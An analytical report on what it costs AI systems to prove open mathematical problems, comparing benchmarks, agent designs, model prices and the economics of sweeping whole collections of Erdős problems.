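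The $10,000 figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two solutions. If you treat the 68 conjectures as a random sample of similar problems, that result is compatible with a true solve rate from about 0.4 to 10 percent, so a solution could cost from $3,000 to $80,000. The estimate also applies only to Astra. Someone using any of the other four models would have spent $20,400 without solving a conjecture.

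### What further attempts cost

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. These attempts weren't part of the benchmark, and some conjectures got more of them than others. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures for more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution.

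| Problem | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success | Working time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 (disproved) | 4 | 2 | $405, $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| #74 (disproved) | 6 | 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| #126 (proved) | 4 | 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| #548 (proved) | 3 | 1 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 (proved) | 3 | 1 | $617 | 41 hours |

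Problem #1 is the most historic of these. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The first n powers of 2 work, because every number can be written in binary in only one way, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. A cleverer construction had brought the largest number down to 22 percent of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that it could not go below some fixed percentage of 2^n, but Astra showed that there is no such limit.

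Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is about how many links a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. Astra's proof is surprisingly short. Problem #571 is about the possible growth rates of a similar quantity, and Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five.

The 14 successful attempts in the table cost $4,566 altogether, an average of $326. So a successful run cost a few hundred dollars here too, even though the problems were harder than DeepMind's and the model was newer and more expensive. These runs account for only 2 percent of the spending. Almost all the rest went to failed attempts, including 172 on the 56 conjectures that Astra never solved.

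Those 172 attempts and the six failures on the solved problems make 178 failures. Divided among them, the remaining $215,000 or so comes to an average of about $1,200 per failure, almost four times the cost of a success. The true average is probably a little lower, since some of the money may have gone on attempts that broke down for technical reasons, which Adamczewski and Bloom don't count.

The table also shows how much luck affects the price of a single solution. Astra solved #74 in all six attempts, but the most expensive solution cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. A $100 cap would have cut its successes from six to two on that problem, and from four out of four to none on #126. On the other three problems, every solution cost more than $300, so none could have counted in the benchmark.

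Some of this variation comes from finding different proofs. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions of #74 use three distinct arguments and the four solutions of #126 use three. The arguments for #126 also differ in strength, guaranteeing a number of primes that grows like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2). But the two disproofs of #1 appear to use essentially the same argument, and one still cost more than three times as much as the other.

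### Later solutions to the same conjectures

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, which records solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

At least 12 of the 17 are conjectures that Astra had failed to solve. They turned out to be solvable, so Astra's failures show only that it couldn't solve them in those few attempts, at those budgets, while also having to write a Lean proof. The list gives no costs, so we can't tell whether these solutions cost more or less than the first five.

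The cost of solving problems on this benchmark will also be harder to measure with later models. A model whose training data includes a published proof might reproduce it for a few dollars, which would be a poor measure of what it costs to find the proof. This problem hadn't arisen by the end of October, because every model tested by then was trained on data from before any of the solutions appeared.

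### Integer sequences for a few dollars

Costs were far lower on the 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences that DeepMind had prepared. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave them to ordinary language models in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. Three models tried the whole set with a cap of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski also tested models, including two newer ones, on a random 100 of the conjectures with a cap of $200.

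The last column below is calculated from these results and assumes that every failed attempt spent its whole budget. Adamczewski says failed attempts usually end this way.

| Model | Budget cap | Solve rate | Average successful run | Cost per solution, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% of 492 | $10 | about $130 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 26% of 492 | $6 | about $150 |
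| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 22% of 492 | $9 | about $190 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% of 100 | not reported | over $250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 43% of 100 | not reported | over $260 |

GPT-5.5 had the cheapest successful runs, but Claude Opus 4.8 was the better buy, because it failed less often.

Raising the spending cap yields more proofs but makes each one more expensive. Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much raised the solve rate by around ten percentage points. Neither more elaborate agents nor access to the mathematical literature made a difference.

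AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 of the 492 conjectures, while Opus 4.8 solved 147. DeepMind's team told Adamczewski that AlphaProof Nexus's solutions had cost roughly $10 each on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest. The same system cost a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem.

Many of the conjectures were evidently easy. For example, one was that 43 is the largest number with at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to the number itself. A model proved this for $5. Of the 153 conjectures that Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 solved, about 40 percent cost $3 or less, and the most expensive cost $130.

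Probably few people had tried these conjectures before. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them, and the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequences in 47 percent of them.

At least one of the solved statements is trivial. The original conjecture was that a sequence in the encyclopedia matches, apart from a shift in the numbering, one shown in a figure in someone else's paper. The formal statement defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the $3 proof shows only that a sequence equals itself. Adamczewski didn't recheck the 492 statements and expects that some are misformalizations, which tend to be easier to solve than the real question.

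### The costs that developers announced

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. For at least a decade, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the problems, which included three Erdős problems (#146, #180 and #183). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

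Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) gives $2,000 as the total for all ten, which would be $200 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the same figure to mean less than $2,000 per problem. The announcement refers to a total for "these problems", so $200 each is the more natural reading, but OpenAI didn't break the sum down by problem. At Astra's own prices, which are nearly double Sol's, the total would be close to $4,000.

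Either way, the figure covers only the search for the arguments. People then used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model later wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI gave no cost for that work.

It also left out the problems Astra couldn't solve. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent a lot on each. OpenAI didn't say how many it tried. At $200 each, ten unsolved problems would raise the cost per solution from $200 to $400, and a thousand would raise it to about $20,000.

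The same article reports that Levent Alpöge, who had earlier used Anthropic's Claude Fable to disprove a famous conjecture in algebra, gave Fable the same ten problems. With a generic prompt and no internet access, it solved five of them within a day. Two versions of Fable solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. That test was harder in that it required Lean proofs, but Alpöge also started with a list of problems that another model had just solved. Someone without such a list would have to pay to find out which problems the model can solve.

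QED is an open-source system in which several language-model agents plan, write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested it on 18 research projects proposed by seven experts or groups of experts. It solved five without human guidance during the runs. The experts likened three of the five to work published in specialist journals.

| Solved project | Model | Approximate cost |
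|---|---|---|
| Probability | GPT-5.5 Pro | $1,000 |
| Probability | GPT-5.5 | $200 |
| Algebraic geometry | GPT-5.5 | $100 |
| Fluid dynamics (three problems) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | $600 |
| Inverse problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | $50 |

The average is $390 per solved project. The two probability projects needed the elaborate system, at least with the models of the time. When An and colleagues gave each problem directly to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, none of the ten answers was a complete proof.

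They don't report the cost of the 13 projects that failed. Many of these were on longstanding open problems that experts consider very difficult. If each failure had cost $1,000, as much as the most expensive success, the average cost per solved project would rise from $390 to about $3,000.

### Tao's criticism of the evidence

The gaps in these announcements are typical, according to Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled tests. Companies and researchers announce their successes but not their failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

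FrontierMath Erdős shows how much this can distort a price. If its organizers had announced only the cheapest solution of each conjecture Astra solved, they could truthfully have said that an AI system had settled five important Erdős problems, one of them open since 1931, for a total of $1,586. The real spending was about 140 times as much.

The table compares the tests and announcements on the number of problems tried and the cost of the failures, the two facts a buyer would need most.

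| System and problems | Solved | Cost per successful run | Cost per solution, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 9 of 353 | a few hundred dollars | not published |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 44 of 492 | about $10 | not published |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard Erdős conjectures, benchmark run | 2 of 68 | $233 | about $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same conjectures, all attempts | 5 of 68 | $326 | over $44,000 |
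| Claude Opus 4.8, integer sequences | 147 of 492 | $10 | about $130 |
| Internal version of Astra, OpenAI's selection | 10 of an unknown number | about $200, or up to $2,000 | not published |
| QED, experts' research projects | 5 of 18 | $390 | not published |

Most of Tao's criticism does not apply to the tests on hard Erdős conjectures and integer sequences, because their organizers fixed the list of problems and the budget in advance, reported every result and gave the models no help. It applies in part to DeepMind's paper, which discloses the 344 failures but not their cost. An and colleagues disclose the number of failed projects but describe only some of them, partly because mathematicians are still working on the others. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the number of failures nor their cost.

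Tao cites the First Proof project as one example of better evidence. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had already solved but never posted online, so a model couldn't have seen the answers. The organizers ran four AI systems on them, and experts refereed the proofs. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Unlike open problems, these were certain to have solutions. A more recent study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), reports Lean proofs for nine of 100 conjectures.

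None of the tests on open problems fully shows how much a model relied on existing literature. A model can't copy a complete solution that doesn't exist, but it can combine known techniques that nobody had combined before. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

### Why you can't rank the systems by price

Costs per solved problem aren't directly comparable across systems because the problems differ too much in difficulty. Even within AlphaProof Nexus's own results, a success cost about 30 times as much on an Erdős problem as on an integer sequence. So a system that solves easy conjectures for $10 each isn't necessarily more efficient than one that solves famous problems for $300 each.

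The prices are also for different products. A Lean proof needs no expert to check its logic, but it can take far more work to write than one in ordinary prose. Epoch AI gives the example of an Erdős problem about distances between points. An OpenAI model found an 18-page prose proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose proof could cite.

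In FrontierMath Erdős, the $300 had to pay for both the idea and the Lean proof, so some of Astra's failures may have been correct arguments that it couldn't finish translating into Lean. The cost of OpenAI's ten results excludes the Lean proofs, which makes them look cheaper.

QED doesn't produce Lean proofs, so experts had to check its work, and its costs leave out their time. Checking could have taken them considerable time, but QED's own checking agents filtered out many bad proofs first. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 for checking, the agents rejected 197 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts also accepted the remaining 17. First Proof needed about thirty referees for 39 submissions, and the computing cost doesn't include their work either.

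The cost figures also differ in the token prices they use. OpenAI priced Astra's work as if it had used a cheaper model, which almost halved the total. Adamczewski and Bloom did the same at first but later corrected the pricing.

Human help is the hardest part to price. The experts who worked with QED supplied questions from their own research, often ones they had reason to think were worth attempting. OpenAI chose which problems to give Astra and which results to announce, and Willison complained that the company hadn't published its prompts. People also chose the problems in the fixed-budget tests, but before seeing which ones a model could solve.

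The fairest comparisons are between systems that worked on the same formal statements. On the integer sequences, AlphaProof Nexus and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged about $10 per successful run, but Opus 4.8 solved more than three times as many. The $121 average for Meta's h1, mentioned earlier, suggests that a different agent could repeat most of DeepMind's Erdős solutions for low hundreds of dollars each.

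## What determines the price, and is it falling?

The price of a proof depends on how hard the problem is, which model the agent uses and how efficiently the agent uses it. For problems of a fixed difficulty, the price is falling fast. On one collection of competition problems, the cost per solution fell about eightfold in ten months. Most of the fall comes from better models and agents rather than from token prices, which have risen for some leading models.

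### DeepMind's four agents

DeepMind's reruns of its nine solved statements show how much an agent's design matters when the model stays the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro: the basic agent, the basic agent with AlphaProof, the basic agent with a shared pool of ranked drafts, and the full agent, which has both additions.

The basic agent solved all nine statements, which surprised the team. They had chosen the full agent for the original search because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems at the time. They think the basic agent caught up partly because language models had improved and partly because Lean's error messages keep a model's reasoning on track.

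On five of the nine statements, every design succeeded in at least 90 percent of its tries. The table shows the other four statements. For the first two designs, a try is a set of ten separate attempts. For the other two, it is one attempt by a team of ten sessions.

| Statement | Basic agent | Basic agent with AlphaProof | Basic agent with shared pool | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #12 (i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
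| #125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| #138, differences variant | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| #152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The main cost comparison covers these four statements plus #12 (ii) and #26. On #125 and #138, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent, whether or not the basic agent used AlphaProof. On the other four, the full agent cost roughly twice as much. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent saved money on #12 (ii) and #125 but made no clear difference elsewhere.

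These costs include only successful runs. Counting failures would widen the cost gaps between designs on #125 and #152, because the more expensive design for each problem also failed far more often.

Each agent had only ten tries per problem, so the full agent's lead on #125, five successes to one, is weak evidence. If the two agents were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in seven. A gap as large as the basic agent's lead on #152, eight successes to one, would occur less than one time in a hundred.

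The choice of statements also favors the full agent, because it had already solved all nine. The basic agent might have solved some of the 344 statements that the full agent failed to solve, but the comparison doesn't include them.

### How ranking and AlphaProof can save or waste money

Ten separate sessions may each spend hours proving the same small steps. With a shared pool, each can build on the others' progress and replace a bad plan with a better one.

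To rank the drafts, Gemini 3 Flash judges how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining gaps are and how new the approach is. The program converts the results into ratings like those of chess players. Each new episode then starts from whichever of the 64 highest-rated drafts has the highest priority:

priority = rating + 0.2 × √(all picks so far) ÷ (picks of this draft + 1)

The rating in this formula runs from 0 to 1. After 100 picks, the bonus is 2 for a draft that no session has tried and 0.2 for one that sessions have tried nine times. So a promising new draft gets picked quickly, and after that it needs a high rating to keep getting picked.

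Ranking drafts is cheap, but it wastes money when it sends sessions to bad ones. Flash's instructions prohibit drafts that leave the central idea of the proof as a gap, yet many of the highest-rated drafts from DeepMind's failed searches had this flaw. On a hopeless problem, every draft may have it, and then no ranking would help.

Sharing drafts may also make the ten sessions' approaches too similar. That could explain why both designs with a pool did so badly on #152, where ten independent searches may have been more likely to find the right idea.

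The pool helps only when several sessions run at once. With a single session, the full agent did worse than the basic agent. With three or six sessions, it was cheaper than with the usual ten on the easier statements, but no better on the hardest.

AlphaProof can save money by taking over routine steps. In DeepMind's sample episode on #125, Gemini sent it four gaps, and it closed three of them in ten minutes. Gemini split the fourth into simpler steps, and AlphaProof finished the rest in under three minutes. It can also prove that the statement in a gap is false, so Gemini doesn't waste tokens trying to prove it.

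When AlphaProof can do neither, the call uses chip time and gives Gemini little to work from. The full agent's instructions still require it to call AlphaProof often.

### Cheaper systems that solved nothing

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried to solve the nine statements with smaller, cheaper models. They ran the basic agent with Gemini 3 Flash and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, making 100 attempts per statement with a 24-hour limit. They also gave the Flash version access to AlphaProof. None of these systems solved any of the statements.

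AlphaProof on its own solved none either, with about 64 chip hours per problem. At the hourly price implied by DeepMind's estimate, that is about $140 per problem, more than some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful runs cost.

Flash's cheaper tokens are no saving on a problem Flash can't solve. On easier problems, a small model can be the better buy.

### Meta's h1

Moalla and colleagues made a stronger case for simple agents in October 2026 with h1, the Meta agent that repeated several of DeepMind's solutions. They asked whether elaborate designs are worth building, given a good model and a large enough budget.

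In h1, the model edits a Lean file, and Lean compiles it after every edit. The model can also search Lean's mathematical library, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof separately. A checker examines the file when the model submits it or after a fixed number of turns, whichever comes first. If the proof fails, another call to a language model summarizes what the agent has proved, what went wrong and which library theorems looked useful. The main model then starts a new conversation with the file and this summary.

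DeepMind's basic agent works much the same way but has no dedicated search tools. The table compares the three agents on the five statements that each solved at least once (#26, #138, #152 and both parts of #12). All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agent | Solve rate | Average successful run |
|---|---|---|
| h1, single attempts | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic agent, sets of three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
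| Full agent, team of ten sessions | 76% | $317 |

The real difference is probably larger because the full agent's $317 excludes AlphaProof, which would add about $60. The costs for h1 also include Google's higher prices for long requests, while DeepMind's don't.

Moalla and colleagues blame the connection between h1 and Lean for the timeouts that ended every attempt on #125. DeepMind's basic agent, which is just as simple, occasionally solved #125. Including #125 lowers h1's solve rate to 69 percent, slightly below the full agent's 72 percent.

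The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. The detailed instructions tell the model not to give up just because a problem is open. They also forbid the summaries from calling a problem impossible, because the model might read that in its next conversation and stop trying. With a $150 cap per attempt, one attempt with the detailed instructions solved more of the Erdős statements than six attempts with two-sentence instructions.

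Moalla and colleagues then ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, and it solved eight, or 3.4 percent:

- **Two variants of Erdős problems.** For #138, h1 proved that the van der Waerden number W(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 2^k. The other variant belongs to #337 and concerns sums of pairs from a sparse set.
- **Three conjectures about integer sequences.** All three come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.
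- **One problem in quantum theory.** h1 proved that a certain highly entangled state exists for nine particles with ten levels each.
- **Two conjectures about graphs.** Both had faulty formal statements, which the team corrected before h1 proved them.

This solve rate isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's 2.5 percent, because both the targets and the model were different.

### Why one long attempt can cost less than several short ones

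Restarting an agent from scratch means paying for the same groundwork again. Suppose proving the routine parts of a theorem costs $50, and each further $50 of exploration has a one in three chance of finding the key idea. Finding it takes three explorations on average, so the proof costs an average of $200 if the agent keeps its earlier work. If the agent starts over after each failure, every attempt costs $100 and the average rises to $300.

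The difference is similar for h1. On the five Erdős statements, single attempts cost $138 on average, including failures. Running three attempts at once and stopping them all at the first proof cost $202 to reach at least the same solve rate.

Running several attempts at once can still be cheaper when a lucky run costs very little. The hypothetical agent from earlier finds a proof for $1 in 80 percent of attempts and spends $100 on each of the others, half of which fail. A solution costs $23 if you run one attempt at a time, but $10 if you run two at once and stop both at the first proof, because a quick success usually saves you from paying for a slow run.

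Repetition did help h1 on #152. With ten attempts at once, it solved the statement 87.5 percent of the time, at an average cost of $483 including failures. Up to that budget, ten attempts did better than fewer. The best number of attempts depends on the problem and is hard to predict.

A long attempt can also be split into several conversations. Rereading cached text is cheap, but models tend to work less well as a conversation grows. Moalla and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. h1 solved 50 problems when it started a new conversation after every turn, 72 with ten turns per conversation, and 60 with 200 turns.

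*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a further saving from short conversations. Its system splits a theorem into smaller goals and gives each its own conversation, so the model doesn't have to reread work on the others. The system also predicts what each goal would cost to prove and works on the unfinished proof that looks cheapest to complete.

They compared it with an agent that uses one long conversation, running both with the same model on 80 Putnam problems with a $3 budget. The average cost fell from $1.44 to $0.95, and the solve rate rose from 80 to 96 percent. They didn't test it against h1, but the result suggests that some added structure can still pay for itself.

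### Better agents, better models and token prices

A benchmark of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, none of them open problems, helps separate the causes of falling costs. Half are research results that mathematicians have already proved, and most of the others are simple tests of definitions. The table shows the budget cap at which each of three systems solved 66 of the statements.

| Agent | Model | Budget cap per problem | Price per million output tokens |
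|---|---|---|---|
| Development version of AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $100 | $12 |
| h1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | $12 |
| h1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | $30 |

Moalla and colleagues had to infer which model DeepMind's agent used, but *Formal Conjectures* confirms that it was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two rows therefore differ only in the agent. The saving is at most fourfold, since DeepMind's agent might also have solved 66 with a cap below $100.

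The last two rows show the effect of a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Gemini's, yet Sol reached the same score on a much smaller budget. At Sol's prices, $9 buys about as many tokens as $3.60 does at Gemini's, so Sol needed roughly a seventh of the tokens.

**Better use of Lean and cached text.** The agent's effect can be much larger than fourfold. AxProverBase, another simple agent, writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback, so it pays for a lot of expensive output and reuses almost no cached text. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 cap, it solved 18 of the 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69.

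On one of these problems, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 versions of the proof without success. More than half of them failed because they imported a part of Lean's library that didn't exist. h1, where the whole library is already loaded, solved the same problem for 15 cents with 20 small edits.

Letting the model think for longer can also lower the cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro set to low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 problems at an average of $20.63. At high effort it solved 99 at $5.34, because it made far fewer failed edits.

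Better models can lower the price, because they need fewer tokens for the same proof and can make an elaborate agent unnecessary. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved nine of 23 graduate-level theorems, and the more elaborate agent MerLean solved ten. With the next version, Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13. Its successful runs averaged $49, compared with $118 for MerLean on the older model. MerLean would probably improve with the newer model too.

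OpenAI raised the output price of its main models from $14 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 to $30 for GPT-5.5, and launched GPT-5.6 Sol at the same $30. Anthropic charged $25 for every version of Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.8. Even the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a very cheap Chinese model, rose from $0.28 in April to $0.66 for the version released at the end of July. Moalla and colleagues used the April price, while Jain and colleagues paid the later one.

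Cheap tokens lower the cost once a cheap model is good enough for the job. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at the April price, h1 solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems for about $1.08 per problem tried. But these savings don't necessarily carry over to open problems, as DeepMind's results with the smaller Gemini models show.

### How fast the price is falling

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a second system for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. In its most intensive mode, AlphaProof used a great deal of computing to first train itself on many variants of a problem.

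In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, November 2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues give AlphaProof's solve rates at four levels of computing per problem. The table shows these rates for two types of olympiad problem. The dollar amounts are rough. They assume $2.18 per chip hour, the price implied by DeepMind's 2026 estimate, but the 2025 paper doesn't say which generation of chip AlphaProof ran on.

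| Computing per problem | Approximate cost | Algebra solved | Combinatorics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | $0.07 | 44.8% | 11.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | $26 | 53.1% | 13.5% |
| 50 chip-days | $2,600 | 67.9% | 17.6% |
| 500 chip-days | $26,000 | 72.6% | 20.3% |

In 2026, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six of that year's olympiad problems for about $8 each. The price of solving a hard olympiad problem therefore fell from thousands of dollars to less than ten. Easier problems were already cheap, since AlphaProof could solve almost half of the algebra problems for a few cents each.

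PutnamBench, the full set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, gives a better measure of how fast the price has fallen recently. By December 2025, a commercial system called Aleph Prover had solved 95 percent of them at $54 per solved problem. By October 2026, Moalla and colleagues had reported the same solve rate for h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $6.32 per problem tried. That is about $6.60 per solved problem, or an eighth of Aleph Prover's price ten months earlier.

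The price fell more steeply at a lower solve rate. Aleph Prover had solved 76 percent at $23 per solved problem in November 2025, and h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash later matched that rate for about 60 cents, roughly a fortieth of the price. At DeepSeek's later token prices, the fall would be closer to 15- to 25-fold.

These figures may overstate the progress somewhat, because newer models could have seen more solutions to old Putnam problems in training. They also compare different companies' systems, so they can't show how much of the fall came from the models and how much from the agents.

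There is less evidence for open problems. On the five Erdős statements, the average cost of a successful run fell from $317 for DeepMind's full agent in May to $121 for h1 in October. The model and its token prices were the same, so the drop was entirely due to the change of agent. It will be hard to extend the comparison to newer models, because their training data may include DeepMind's published proofs.

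### Why spending can still rise

As the easy problems get solved, the remaining ones cost more to solve. The last two problems on PutnamBench are an extreme example. h1 tried all 672 problems with GPT-5.5 for about $6,200 and solved 670. Moalla and colleagues then made eight more attempts at each of the last two. One had a faulty formal statement, and seven of the eight attempts succeeded after it was corrected. Only one of the eight attempts at the other problem succeeded. Solving these two problems added about $5,800, nearly doubling the total.

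The same thing happens when you raise the budget cap. On the 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 under a $25 cap and 73 under a $150 cap. The seven additional solutions required a cap six times as high, which also applied to the 27 statements h1 still failed to solve.

Cheaper proofs also encourage people to try harder problems. Each solution to a hard Erdős conjecture in Epoch AI's test cost about $10,000, even with a newer model than DeepMind's. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to Moalla and colleagues, that took about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours.

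## What would it cost to search whole collections of open problems?

One $300 attempt at each of 650 open problems would cost $195,000. If 2.5 percent of the attempts succeeded, which was AlphaProof Nexus's solve rate on the Erdős statements, the search would produce about 16 solutions at $12,000 each. Repeating it with the same system would cost almost as much and find fewer solutions. OpenAI has run the largest search of this kind so far, on about 4,000 problems, and the computing may have cost from $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

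A search like this is a sweep: one system tries every problem in a collection, and nobody picks out the promising ones first.

### The cost of one pass

Bloom's catalog listed 652 Erdős problems as open in August 2026, so 650 is a realistic number. Ten months earlier, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. The catalog has since grown to more than 1,200 problems, so new entries have partly replaced those that people and AI systems solved.

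The table gives the cost per solution for different budget caps and solve rates, assuming that every attempt spends its whole budget.

| Cap per problem | Cost of the sweep | 1% solved (6 or 7) | 2.5% solved (16) | 5% solved (32 or 33) | 10% solved (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $32,500 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $300 | $195,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| $1,000 | $650,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

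A $300 cap would have stopped AlphaProof Nexus before it found some of its solutions. But GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of Bloom's 68 hard conjectures under the same cap, so a 2.5 percent success rate is a reasonable guess for a system from late 2026.

A higher cap also produces more solutions. But if the cap rises from $300 to $1,000, the solve rate has to rise from 2.5 to 8.3 percent to keep the cost per solution at $12,000.

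The last few solutions also cost far more than the average. On the integer sequence conjectures, ten times the spending raised the solve rate by only about ten percentage points. Suppose a $5 cap solves 20 percent of such conjectures at $2 per success, and a $50 cap solves 30 percent at $10 per success. Counting failures, which use the full cap, the average solution costs $22 with the low cap and $127 with the high one. Each additional solution gained by raising the cap costs about $340.

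### Why a second pass finds less

A second pass through the remaining 634 problems would probably yield fewer than 16 new solutions, the number expected if every problem had the same 2.5 percent chance of being solved on every attempt. An agent solves some problems easily and never solves most of the others. The first pass removes many of the easy ones, and an agent that failed on a problem once is likely to fail on it again for the same reason.

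The yield can fall quickly, even in a simple model. Suppose the agent can solve 5 percent of the 650 problems, and each $300 attempt at one of those has a 50 percent chance of success. The first pass then solves 2.5 percent of the 650, as before.

| Pass | Problems left | Cost | New solutions | Cost per new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 650 | $195,000 | 16 | $12,000 |
| Second | 634 | $190,000 | 8 | $23,400 |
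| Third | 626 | $188,000 | 4 | $46,200 |
| Fourth | 622 | $186,000 | 2 | $91,800 |

The price roughly doubles each time because the agent has half as many solvable problems left but still has to try all the ones it can't solve.

The number of new solutions falls more steeply for a more consistent agent. If the agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each problem within its ability, and the first pass again yields 16 solutions, the second pass yields only one or two, at about $117,000 each. DeepMind's full agent was about that consistent on most of the nine statements it had already solved, but its 344 failures may include several problems it would solve only occasionally.

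Raising the spending cap for the second pass helps only with problems that need a longer search. When Adamczewski and Bloom allowed Astra to spend more than $300, it solved three more conjectures but left the other 63 unsolved.

### When to stop working on a problem

The rule for a single problem is to keep spending as long as

chance that the next dollar solves it × value of a solution > $1

A $300 attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the value of a solution exceeds $300. In the model above, the first attempt at a problem has a 2.5 percent chance of success, so you would have to value a solution at more than $12,000.

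Each failed attempt at a problem lowers the chance that the next will succeed. Suppose the agent could solve 50 out of 1,000 such problems, and the first pass would solve 25. That leaves 975 problems, including 25 the agent could still solve. A second attempt at one of these has about a 1.3 percent chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than $23,400. After two failures, the threshold rises to $46,200. Someone who values a solution at $30,000 should therefore try each problem at most twice.

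The rule justifies spending far more on important problems. If a solution is worth $1 million, another $300 attempt makes sense even if its chance of success is 0.03 percent.

If you took "the next dollar" literally, you would never start on a hard problem, because the agent has to do groundwork first and the first dollar almost never finds a proof. It is better to ask whether any larger amount, such as $300 or $2,000, would be worth spending as a whole.

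The hard part is estimating the chance of success. A Lean draft shows exactly which steps the agent has proved, but counting them doesn't reliably measure progress. An agent can prove nine easy steps and leave all the difficulty in the tenth, as AlphaProof Nexus often did in its failed searches.

### Starting with a cheap pass

You can sweep a collection by spending a little on each problem, then more on the ones that look promising.

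Suppose again that $300 per problem would solve 16 of the 650, and that three of those would take less than $50 each. (DeepMind's cheapest statement, #741 (ii), cost at most about $22 on average.) A first pass at $50 per problem costs $32,500 and finds those three. You then rank the other 647 by how promising they look and spend $300 on each of the top 130, for another $39,000. If those 130 include nine of the 13 remaining solvable problems, you have 12 solutions for $71,500.

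| Plan | Total cost | Solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 for every problem | $195,000 | 16 | $12,000 |
| $50 for every problem, then $300 for the best 130 | $71,500 | 12 | $6,000 |
| The same, but with a useless ranking | $71,500 | 5 or 6 | $12,800 |
| $50 for every problem, then $300 for all the rest | $226,600 | 16 | $14,200 |

The staged plan halves the cost per solution but misses four solutions. Finding those four would mean trying the other 517 problems at $300 each, which comes to about $38,800 per solution. The saving comes almost entirely from the ranking. Choosing the 130 problems at random would do slightly worse than a flat budget.

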